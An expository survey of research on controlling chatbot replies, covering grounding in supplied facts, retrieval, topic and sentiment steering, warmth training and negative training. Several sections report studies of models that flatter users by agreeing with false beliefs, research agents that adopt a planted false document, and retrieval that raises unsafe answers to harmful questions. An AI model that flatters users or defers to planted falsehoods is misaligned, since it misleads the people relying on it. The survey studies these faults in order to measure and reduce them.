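$$M_{ab} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b \text{ comes after } a,\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ and } b \text{ are in different phrases, or in different page sentences},\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is in a phrase and } b \text{ in a sentence without that phrase},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

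### The Reddit experiment

Wu and colleagues started from a small DialoGPT with 117 million parameters and trained it on 390,000 Reddit replies to discussions of web pages. They kept only replies that shared a phrase with the page. The table shows results with phrases taken from the real replies.

| Input besides the conversation | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.049 |
| The page | 0.67 | 0.075 |
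| Sentences that contain the phrases | 1.58 | 0.111 |
| The phrases | 2.65 | 0.107 |
| The phrases and their sentences | 3.22 | 0.113 |
| The same, with inductive attention | 3.26 | 0.116 |

The page alone helped only a little, partly because a whole page didn't fit in the model's input, so the model got a random selection of sentences. Selecting the right sentences instead more than doubled BLEU, even when the model never saw the phrases. The BLEU scores overstate how much the phrases help, because the phrases come from the same real replies that serve as references, and a model can raise its score by repeating them.

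Pairwise comparisons by human judges are better evidence. The judges found the full system's replies more relevant than those of a model given the phrases but no facts in 42.1% of cases, and less relevant in 34.4%. The full system won by 69.8% to 16.1% against a model that was given the page but had the phrases forced into its replies only during decoding. Inductive attention itself made a smaller difference to relevance, with 38.1% of comparisons favoring the system that used it and 33.3% favoring the one without it.

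Judges also found the full system more consistent with the page than the model without facts, by 37.6% to 31.0%. That is a modest gain, given that accuracy is the main reason to supply facts. The team had removed some cases that were too offensive to show to judges, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether facts or phrases made replies more toxic.

Phrases from the real replies, together with their sentences, raised BLEU about sixfold over the conversation alone, while predicted phrases slightly lowered it, from 1.31 to between 1.23 and 1.26. The team scored the output against up to five human replies and kept the best match, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table, but the direction of change is informative. Judges still preferred the system with predicted phrases for informativeness and relevance in 32% of cases, against 20% to 21% for the version that saw only the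 conversation. The model can find something worth mentioning on a page without being able to tell from it what a particular person wanted to say.

Even a good phrase doesn't guarantee a substantial reply. In a discussion of Japanese scientists naming a new element, the phrase "periodic table" led the model to reply that it was "pretty sure" the periodic table was a great legacy in chemistry, a claim already on the page in nearly the same words.

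### Keeping a chatbot to its source

Human conversations are poor examples of sticking to supplied facts. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers, one partner can look things up in Wikipedia. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) found in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* that 44% of this partner's replies were in the first person, and a classifier labeled only 23% as following from the Wikipedia passage. A model trained on these replies will also mix facts with opinions and invented personal stories.

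The team trained models with control tokens, as See and colleagues did for questions, but for three signs of faithfulness to the evidence:

- Objective voice: whether the reply avoids words like "I" and "my".
- Word overlap: the share of the reply's words that also occur in the evidence, sorted into low, medium and high.
- Entailment: whether the classifier judges that the evidence implies the reply.

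When the model generates replies, the team sets all three tokens to their most faithful values. They also tried resampling, in which the model writes up to ten replies and stops at the first that passes all three tests. Resampling works without retraining the model.

Three raters scored 100 replies from each version of the T5 model on scales from 1 to 5. Relevance here means that the reply follows naturally from the previous message.

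| Version | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Resampling | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Control tokens | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Both | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

Control tokens made replies much more faithful but slightly less relevant, and the drop in relevance was statistically significant. Adding resampling recovered most of the lost relevance but made replies somewhat less faithful. Fluency was nearly perfect throughout. Nobody rated how much they enjoyed the conversation, and enjoyment might have fallen more than relevance did.

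The individual replies suggest why. In one conversation, a person who had just heard about unicycling said they had no sense of balance. The uncontrolled model sympathised, while the controlled one recited that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". The tokens also don't ensure a correct answer. When asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the George Foreman grill, a controlled model replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois", although the evidence named only Boehm as its creator. Word overlap is an especially weak check, since a reply can reverse the source's meaning by dropping "not" and still take every word from it.

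### One message, high and low settings

In another of the team's examples, a redhead says that growing up was tough but that things are getting better. The supplied evidence is a Wikipedia sentence about how rare red hair is.

| Setting | Reply | Words found in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three tokens high | "red hair occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population." | 10 of 10 |
| No tokens | "i love red hair. it's so common in 1-2% of the human population." | 8 of 13 |
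| All three tokens low | "I got teased for my red hair too! I'm glad things are better now." | 2 of 14 |

The first two replies are real outputs from T5. The third is made up, because Rashkin and colleagues didn't test the low settings. The high-setting reply is true but ignores what the person said about their childhood, while the low-setting reply responds to the person but includes an invented childhood for the chatbot.

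A better reply might be "That sounds hard, and I'm glad it's getting better. Only one or two people in a hundred have red hair!" But it would have low word overlap with the evidence and would probably fail the entailment test, because the evidence contains no sympathy. The three measures can't distinguish sympathy from made-up facts. A developer could avoid this by testing only the sentences that state facts. Setting a single token isn't enough either, because T5 wrote that it had red hair when only word overlap was set to high.

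### Does retrieval make assistants more specific?

Current assistants often get facts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's message and adds them to the model's input.

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) tested this on replies to hate speech, where stock phrases about respect are a common fault. The system searched about 33,000 documents from the United Nations and the European Union and limited each reply to two sentences. With the best of three search methods, GPT-4o-mini's distinct-2, a measure of variety in word pairs, rose from 0.104 to 0.153. The other three models' replies also became more varied.

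Twenty-six volunteers then rated replies to ten hateful messages on scales from 1 to 3. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's score for adding accurate facts rose from 1.89 to 2.41, but its relevance rose only from 2.60 to 2.68, and Llama's relevance fell slightly. Retrieval clearly made replies more factual and varied but hardly more relevant, perhaps because they were already fairly relevant without it. GPT-4o-mini's score on an automatic safety measure fell from 0.993 to 0.982, and Damo and colleagues suspect that noise in the retrieved passages caused the drop.

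Developers can also train a model to state more facts from memory, but the results depend heavily on what they reward. The obvious choice is precision, the share of a reply's claims that are true. But a reply with one true claim has a precision of 100%, while one with 48 true claims out of 50 has 96%, so this reward favors saying very little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models trained this way gave shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well could also lead to true but irrelevant claims. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

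Their solution combines three terms. For a reply with $T$ claims, $F$ of them true, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J,$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the reply to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and the number of true claims by 23%.

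Those gains have proved hard to repeat. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one, and found none better overall than the untrained model. Under this method, 36% of biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. The team had the resources for only a tenth of the original training, so the full method may still work. Their case against the measurements is stronger. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Padding can therefore raise a factuality score, much as gibberish can raise distinct-n.

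### Copying the source or ignoring it

A model given a document may simply recite it. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) describe a user who asks whether the chatbot knew that the basketball player Stephen Curry has a brother. A poor reply copies out the brother's scoring record and latest transfer. Greedy decoding encourages this copying. Sampling makes replies more natural but also causes more errors.

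Their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), computes each word's probability twice, once with the document $k$ and once without it, and combines the two:

$$p(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1-\alpha}\; p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the first word is either "On", which begins the document's sentence, or "Yes". "On" has a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.01 without it, while "Yes" has 0.1 and 0.5. The combined scores are about 0.08 for "On" and 0.22 for "Yes", so the reply starts by answering the user. Later it has to name the brother's team. "Charlotte" has a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.1 without it, while "Dallas" has 0.02 and 0.4. The scores are about 0.30 and 0.09, so the reply uses the document's fact. The method raises $\alpha$ when the two sets of probabilities differ greatly. It also gives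 a bonus to words closely linked to the document.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on conversations with supplied facts. Context-aware decoding is an earlier method that exaggerates the influence of those facts. Higher is better in every column.

| Decoding | Replies judged faithful | Variety | Rewording instead of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
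| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Context-aware | 90.4% | 29.2 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe was the most faithful and nearly as varied as sampling, but it copied about as much as greedy decoding. Without its bonus for words linked to the document, it copied less, but the share of faithful replies fell to 85.5%. CoDe therefore reduces the trade-off without removing it. Human raters found CoDe's replies more natural, preferring them 1.5 times as often as greedy ones.

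Models can also fail to use a source at all. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that even capable small models struggle to base their answers on the passages they retrieve. This failure is easy to miss because a model may already know the answer. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends asking the same questions with no evidence, with only the necessary evidence, with a full document, and with retrieved passages. If the answers are just as good with no evidence, the source probably contributed little.

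### When the source is false or harmful

A model that follows its source closely also repeats the source's mistakes. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models read a misleading passage before answering. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood and only 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory. Most of the rest were wrong in some other way.

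Larger models also defer to the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false statement before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. They followed the statement less often on well-known subjects. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt had no instruction about whether to trust the statement, and a user who supplies a text often wants an answer based on it. When instructed to use their own knowledge, models followed the statement far less often, between 6% and 71% of the time depending on the model.

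Checking facts is more clearly part of the task for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added one credible-looking false document to the agents' search results. On average, 54.7% of the reports then adopted its false conclusion, compared with none before. Five models had each judged all of these documents misleading when asked to verify them, and three of those models also powered the affected agents. The models could recognise the falsehoods but often didn't check for them during another task. Telling the agents to verify their evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

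Dangerous sources have a similar effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, such as how to build a bomb, with different Wikipedia articles in the input. Every model gave the most unsafe replies when one of the articles contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B then correctly answered 41.3% of the harmful questions, compared with 6.4% without articles. Replies were safest when the articles were on unrelated topics, probably in part because the models had nothing to answer from.

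It is less clear whether harmless articles on the same topic also make models less safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that they often do. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of harmful questions without documents, 7.9% with safe documents and 31.5% with unsafe ones. In one case, a model used an article about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no increase in unsafe replies in three of their five models, a slight one in Phi and a clearer one in Qwen. The two studies used different models and questions. An and colleagues also relied on other models to decide which documents were safe, so some of the "safe" ones may have contained useful hints.

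For insults and slurs, the evidence is less direct. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that toxic prompts often drew toxic replies while harmless prompts mostly didn't, but a prompt isn't the same as a retrieved source. A control for word overlap could make an offensive source more dangerous, since a reply that copied an insult verbatim would score perfectly. Rashkin and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that their sources are reliable and unbiased before using such controls.

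## What do topic and sentiment controls change?

Topic and sentiment controls restrict a reply less than supplied facts do. The developer specifies that the reply should be about sport, for example, or sound cheerful, and the model chooses the content. A classifier can check this from the reply alone, but a reply that is as cheerful as the developer wanted can still be the wrong thing to say.

### Keeping to a topic

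Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, wanted replies that take up the subject of the user's message. They changed the score that beam search gives to a reply $y$ while building it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \alpha\,(T_x \cdot T_y) + \beta\,(E_x \cdot E_y).$$

$T_x$ and $T_y$ are the proportions of the message and the reply that belong to each of 50 topics, which a separate model found in the training conversations. Words like "the" hardly affect these proportions. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are embeddings of the two texts. Each dot product is larger when the texts are more alike, and the developer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

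This version of the marathon example uses invented numbers and only two topics. The message is 80% sport and 20% food. "That's great!" has no clear topic, so it counts as half sport and half food, and its topic term is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A question about the last few miles is 90% sport and 10% food, so its topic term is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If their log-probabilities are −2 and −4 respectively and $\alpha$ is 10, the question scores higher, with a total of −4 + 10 × 0.74 = 3.4 against −2 + 10 × 0.5 = 3.0.

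The team trained the chatbot on film subtitles and tested it on 1,000 exchanges from film scripts. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was plausible and whether it added new information. The first row shows results for Li and colleagues' reranking method, which favors replies that make the message easier to guess.

| Method | Distinct-2 | Plausible | Adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 0.197 | 45.9% | 43.4% |
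| Topic and meaning terms | 0.320 | 35.4% | 54.7% |
| Both | 0.465 | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Human reply | 0.602 | 56.7% | 63.6% |

The new terms made replies more informative but less plausible, and reranking with a wider search restored plausibility. Some replies were still on topic but made no sense. When a character described finding a missing girl's car at a bus terminal, the chatbot answered that "it was parked in a car crash near the road".

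These terms keep the reply on the user's topic, but a developer may want a different topic. In *Steering Output Style and Topic in Neural Response Generation* (2017), Wang, Jojic and colleagues let a person supply a hint of a few words. Their system places the hint on a grid of 1,024 cells. Each cell has its own mix of words, and neighboring cells have similar mixes. The chatbot learns in training how grid positions relate to replies, then receives the hint's position before it writes each word. For the message "I am hungry", one part of the grid leads to sympathy ("Me too") and another to suggestions of food.

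The team combined these hints with styles, such as John F. Kennedy's, by further training a Twitter chatbot on a small set of sentences in each style. Raters found 33% of the Kennedy bot's replies similar to the hinted answer, compared with 22% for a bot with no hint or style. Their average quality was nearly the same, at 2.67 and 2.68 out of 5. Both scores fell between 2 (understandable but unrelated to the message) and 3 (fair), so quality had little room to drop.

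Style was also hard to recognise. Raters attributed 21% of the Kennedy bot's replies to Kennedy, compared with 10% for the plain bot. When another version of the system answered with sentences from his real speeches, the figure was 22%. A low style score may therefore mean that short replies contain too little for raters to identify the speaker.

### Sentiment labels and a critic

In *An Adversarial Approach to High-Quality, Sentiment-Controlled Neural Dialogue Generation*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on about 374,000 Twitter exchanges, using the emojis in each reply to label it positive or negative. The chatbots received the label as an extra input, much like a control token. With this input alone, a sequence-to-sequence model learned little more than a few stock phrases, such as "i'm so happy for you" and "i'm so sad".

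The team therefore added a critic, a second network that takes the message, the label and a reply, and predicts whether a person wrote the reply. The chatbot receives a reward when the critic classifies its reply as human-written, and the critic keeps training on the chatbot's latest replies. In principle, the critic should easily detect a reply with the wrong feeling, because people's replies match their labels. The team also tried a latent variable, a set of random numbers that lets the model represent different ways of answering the same message.

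| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Correct sentiment (classifier) | Correct sentiment (people) | Quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 157.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | 2.1 |
| With critic | 120.3 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 2.9 |
| With latent variable | 81.8 | 75.6% | 73.3% | 3.6 |
| With both | 69.5 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 3.9 |

The latent variable helped more than the critic did. Kong and colleagues suspect that the critic's feedback was less useful because the chatbot's early attempts were poor, while the latent-variable model learned from real replies at every step. Three human judges each rated 30 items, so the last two rows differ in correct sentiment by only about five judgments out of 90.

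The judges who rated sentiment saw only the replies. That is a reasonable way to test the label, but it hides the typical failure of this kind of control, which is a reply that matches the label but doesn't suit the user's message. Suppose a user writes, "My dad went into hospital last night", and the developer has set the label to positive. "That's amazing, I'm so happy for you!" would pass the test, while the kinder reply, "I'm so sorry. How is he?", might fail because "sorry" is a negative word.

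Kong and colleagues' samples include milder cases. When one person wrote that they never got something, the latent-variable model with a positive label replied, "i'm so happy to hear this". When another promised a friend their support and suggested going bowling, the same model with a negative label answered, "wow. i hate you". A developer who wants sadness or disagreement may get hostility, because the negative label covers all three.

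### Nudging DialoGPT toward a style

Kong and colleagues needed conversations labelled by sentiment, but for most styles no labelled conversations exist. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, used labelled sentences from other sources, including film reviews for sentiment and news stories for topics. They left DialoGPT's parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier to recognise each attribute from the model's internal activations.

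The classifier then guides the reply, in an early form of activation steering. Before DialoGPT writes a token, the method calculates which small change to its stored activations $H$ would make the classifier more confident that the reply has the attribute $a$. It adds a step in that direction to a running change $\Delta H$:

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}.$$

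The gradient $\nabla$ sets the direction of each step, $\alpha$ its size, and $\gamma$ how much the method evens out strong and weak gradients. The method repeats the step several times before DialoGPT generates the token. A penalty for moving away from the original word probabilities helps keep the text fluent.

All this took 148.5 seconds per token on the team's graphics card, so a 20-token reply would take about 50 minutes. To make the control usable in conversation, the team had the slow method write a set of replies in each style, then trained adapters to imitate them. An adapter is a small network added to each layer of DialoGPT. It takes the layer's output $o$ and computes

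$$\text{Adapter}(o) = o + \text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(o)\,W^{E}\big)\,W^{D},$$

where LN puts the numbers on a common scale, $W^E$ compresses them into a shorter list, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $W^D$ expands the list to its original length. Only $W^E$ and $W^D$ change in training. Each style adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, and writing a token takes 0.123 seconds.

The team tested the methods on everyday conversations. Each method generated ten candidate replies, and the attribute classifier picked one. Plain DialoGPT's replies were picked the same way, so the baseline already had some control. Separate classifiers then checked whether the replies had the requested attribute.

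| | Plain DialoGPT | Weighted decoding | Nudged activations | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 65.7% | 58.2% | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Negative | 19.4% | 28.9% | 51.7% | 73.1% |
| Business | 17.4% | 19.4% | 47.3% | 68.7% |
| Science and technology | 91.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Sport | 27.9% | 36.8% | 59.2% | 83.1% |
| Perplexity | 39.6 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

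The adapters did better than the method they learned from, and their perplexity was close to plain DialoGPT's. This may be partly because the classifier selected both the replies they trained on and the final replies from those they generated. DialoGPT scored high on science even without steering, probably because Reddit users talk about technology so much.

Human raters agreed that the control worked. When they compared replies for the requested attribute, adapters beat plain DialoGPT 76.0% of the time and nudged activations 61.8% of the time. On humanness, every comparison came out between 48.5% and 51.9%, with no statistically significant differences. Even human replies tied with the chatbots', although raters in Google's evaluation of Meena had put DialoGPT far behind people. Madotto and colleagues' test, in which raters could and often did answer "both", was therefore probably too insensitive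 to detect whether control made the replies worse.

In the sample replies, the adapters relied on a small set of words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", which fits their lower distinct-1 score. After someone described putting up a Christmas tree with colorful lights, the positive adapter wrote, "So creative and creative!! :D", and the negative one called it "the absolute most boring thing. EVER." The slower method gave a more natural complaint, that LED lights always seem to fail. The adapters replaced one kind of generic reply with another, since "That is amazing! I am so excited!!" could follow almost any good news.

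Madotto and colleagues read 200 of the adapters' replies to find out when steering fails. Steering worked well after open-ended messages, but when the conversation left little room for a change of subject or mood, the reply could seem abrupt. Business was a difficult topic because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", also occur in many other topics. Stronger steering didn't solve these problems, and with too many large steps, the slow method's positive setting produced "probably just some fun joy bliss gaming merry great".

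### Control without extra training

Madotto and colleagues still had to train a classifier and an adapter for each style. Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür (2022) trained neither in *Attention Biasing and Context Augmentation for Zero-Shot Control of Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They used a small chatbot already trained to answer from a conversation and a supplied fact, and changed how much attention it gave to each.

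In attention biasing, the developer multiplies the attention on one part of the input, then rescales so that the total is still 100%. If the chatbot gives 20% of its attention to a fact in the input and 80% to the conversation, a bias of 5 on the fact changes the shares to 56% and 44%. This raised human ratings of informativeness from 3.43 to 3.84 out of 5. Relevance (3.76 to 3.81) and the share of replies judged fluent (79.6% to 78.6%) did not change significantly. A bias of 50 made the chatbot almost ignore the conversation, and perplexity rose from 9.7 to 12.2.

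The test somewhat favored the method because the team chose conversations in which the supplied fact was close to what a person had said. Extra attention to a poorly chosen fact would probably make a reply less relevant.

For a feeling or a type of reply, the input contains nothing to emphasize, so the team added a control code beside the conversation. They made the code by encoding a set of example phrases, such as "That's awesome" and "Oh that is great", and averaging the results, which should keep what the phrases have in common and blur the rest. The code had almost no effect by itself, but with attention biased toward it, the average positivity score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

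The same combination raised the share of replies with a question from 29.1% to 35.2%, while relevance fell from 3.70 to 3.56, a drop that could be due to chance. Hazarika and colleagues' method needed less training than See and colleagues' control tokens but gave much weaker control over the question rate. Stronger settings produced more questions but less relevant replies.

### What happens when a model learns to be warm

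Developers want current assistants to sound friendly and caring. These assistants rarely answer bad news with "That's amazing!", but a caring reply may agree with something false. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this risk on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). A revised version with nearly the same results appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

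The team took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They trained the models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual questions.

| Test | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

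Error rates rose by 7.4 points on average, or about 60% relative to the original rates. (The abstract mentions 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.) When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, warm models had error rates 11 points higher than the originals. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) quotes a warm model that was asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack and began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

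To test whether warmth or further training in general caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Telling two models to be warm in a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, also raised their error rates, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from retraining.

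Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this comparison lacks a model trained on neutral replies. They rebuilt the training data at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each of three open models on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. Three of their tests, covering trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, used the same question sets as the earlier study. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell about as much after neutral training (from 65.7% to 59.3%) as after warm training (to 59.8%).

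The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues' neutral replies came from user-shared ChatGPT conversations, and imitating many of them may have harmed the models regardless of tone. Their medical and falsehood tests were also multiple choice, which leaves little room to soften an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues found no general loss on multiple-choice questions either. Shi and colleagues' separate test of agreement with users can't settle the matter because the original models already agreed with the user in more than 93% of cases.

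A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence that tone matters. They trained models on two sets of answers to the same 4,803 requests, which resembled those in the tests. One set was always warm. The other was warm only for emotional support, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, and direct or professional elsewhere. Models trained on either set mostly kept their factual accuracy. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, those trained on the always-warm answers scored 7 to 29 points lower than those trained on the varied ones. Since the requests were the same, the difference probably comes from the tone.

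Varying the tone also has drawbacks. It cut the small Llama's programming score from 43% to 32%, although the other two models' scores changed little. The approach also depends on recognising the kind of conversation, and someone may be both upset and mistaken in the same message.

Instructing models to be accurate can make them less sycophantic but too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When instructed to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic, but seven failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four assistants, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of them colder.

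## Can training against bad replies reduce both dullness and malice?

Prompting a model for accuracy changes the tone of every reply, including those that had nothing wrong with them. Negative training instead lowers the probability of particular bad replies. It can treat "I don't know" and "I hate you" in the same way, so in principle one method could reduce both dullness and malice.

### One method, two faults

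He and Glass begin with a trained chatbot and a rule $c(x,y)$, which equals 1 if $y$ is a bad reply to the message $x$ and 0 otherwise. They want to minimise the expected share of bad replies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each bad reply, training takes a small step in the direction that lowers the reply's log-probability:

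$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{bad}}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Early trials showed that the chatbot also needs ordinary training to keep its original abilities, so a second step raises the probability of a real human reply:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{good}}).$$

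The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 or 1, depending on the experiment.

For malice, the bad replies came from a list of 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid". An automated search found inputs that provoke them. On Ubuntu, a hostile sentence counted as a hit if some input made the model give every word in it a probability above about 1.7%, the typical probability of a word in a real reply. A hit therefore means that the insult is about as probable as an ordinary reply after a certain message, not that the chatbot often insults people. For example, "no one will help you" was a hit after a request to wait a minute.

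The team then searched for hits on a second list of 500 hostile sentences, which the chatbot had not been trained against. In one version, they added 2,000 paraphrases to the training list.

| Conversations | Hits before | Hits after | Hits after, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Film subtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6.0% |

With the paraphrases, perplexity on human replies rose slightly, from 59.5 to 62.1 on Ubuntu, from 42.8 to 43.5 on Switchboard and from 70.8 to 74.1 on film subtitles. However, the training and test lists were very similar. For instance, the chatbot trained against "you are stupid", and the test included "you are so stupid". The results show that training carries over to rewordings, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of malice.

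Training against insults hardly changed ordinary conversation. The ten replies that beam search ranked highest were more than 90% the same before and after. That is good for quality, but it also means that the training did little to reduce dullness.

He and Glass addressed dullness in a separate experiment, where the bad replies were those the chatbot had recently overused. A program counted the chatbot's replies to roughly the last 12,800 messages and marked any reply that exceeded a chosen share of the total. The table shows the strictest threshold used in each case, which was 1% on Switchboard and 0.1% elsewhere. Higher trigram entropy means more varied wording.

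| | Most frequent reply: before | After | People | Trigram entropy: before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 37.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 2.42 | 6.03 | 9.65 |
| Film subtitles | 20% | 0.6% | 0.47% | 4.59 | 8.13 | 10.98 |
| Ubuntu | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 5.92 | 7.55 | 11.32 |

The chatbot stopped relying on its most frequent reply, but its wording was still much less varied than people's. Perplexity rose from 42.8 to 44.3 on Switchboard, from 70.8 to 75.7 on film subtitles and from 59.5 to 60.1 on Ubuntu. On Ubuntu, the team found no setting of the decoding penalty on generally likely replies that outperformed the original chatbot. A critic network, similar to the one Kong and colleagues used for sentiment, made things worse on Switchboard, where the most frequent reply's share rose to 49%.

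Four people compared replies from before and after this training, with 300 comparisons for each dataset.

| | Preferred the original | Preferred the retrained chatbot | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 18.3% | 36.4% | 45.1% |
| Film subtitles | 19.0% | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Ubuntu | 14.0% | 21.3% | 64.6% |

He and Glass call the margin significant for all three datasets, but on film subtitles it is about 11 judgments out of 300, which could easily be chance.

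### What else the training pushes down

Bad replies consist mostly of harmless words, so training against hundreds of sentences like "i hate you" also made the chatbot give "i" and "you" too little probability in normal conversation. He and Glass exempted seven common tokens, including "you", "are" and the token that ends a reply, so that training penalized only "hate" in that sentence. This helped, but nearly all the non-exempt words in the hostile sentences still became less likely. Ideally, they write, training would lower the probability of only the key words. They leave open whether the method can teach a chatbot to be polite.

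The end-of-reply token caused a different problem in the experiment on dullness. Every overused reply contains this token, so penalizing those replies taught the chatbot to avoid stopping, and it produced run-on text such as "a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah i'm satisfied trying not to". Removing the penalty on the token made replies extremely short, so the team settled on a tenth of the normal penalty. Setting the threshold for overused replies too low also led to long or ungrammatical replies.

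Even grammatical replies were sometimes unrelated to the message. In a phone conversation about breeding cats, one speaker said you can't just breed them with anything. The original chatbot answered "i don't know", while the retrained one said it hadn't been to many movies lately. Only the balancing step on human replies directly rewards relevance, and a chatbot can avoid the penalty by saying anything it hasn't said too often.

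### A gentler penalty

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, use a different formula to penalise unwanted words. For a set $C_t$ of words that the model should avoid at step $t$, they add

$$-\sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

to the usual likelihood objective. A word with a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01.

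Negative training and unlikelihood training both lower an unwanted word's raw score, which the network turns into a probability $p$, but by different amounts. A step of negative training lowers the score in proportion to $1-p$, and a step of unlikelihood training lowers it in proportion to $p$. At a probability of 0.01, these factors are 0.99 and 0.01. Negative training therefore pushes hardest on words that are already unlikely, so it is important to stop in time, while unlikelihood training weakens by itself as the word becomes less likely.

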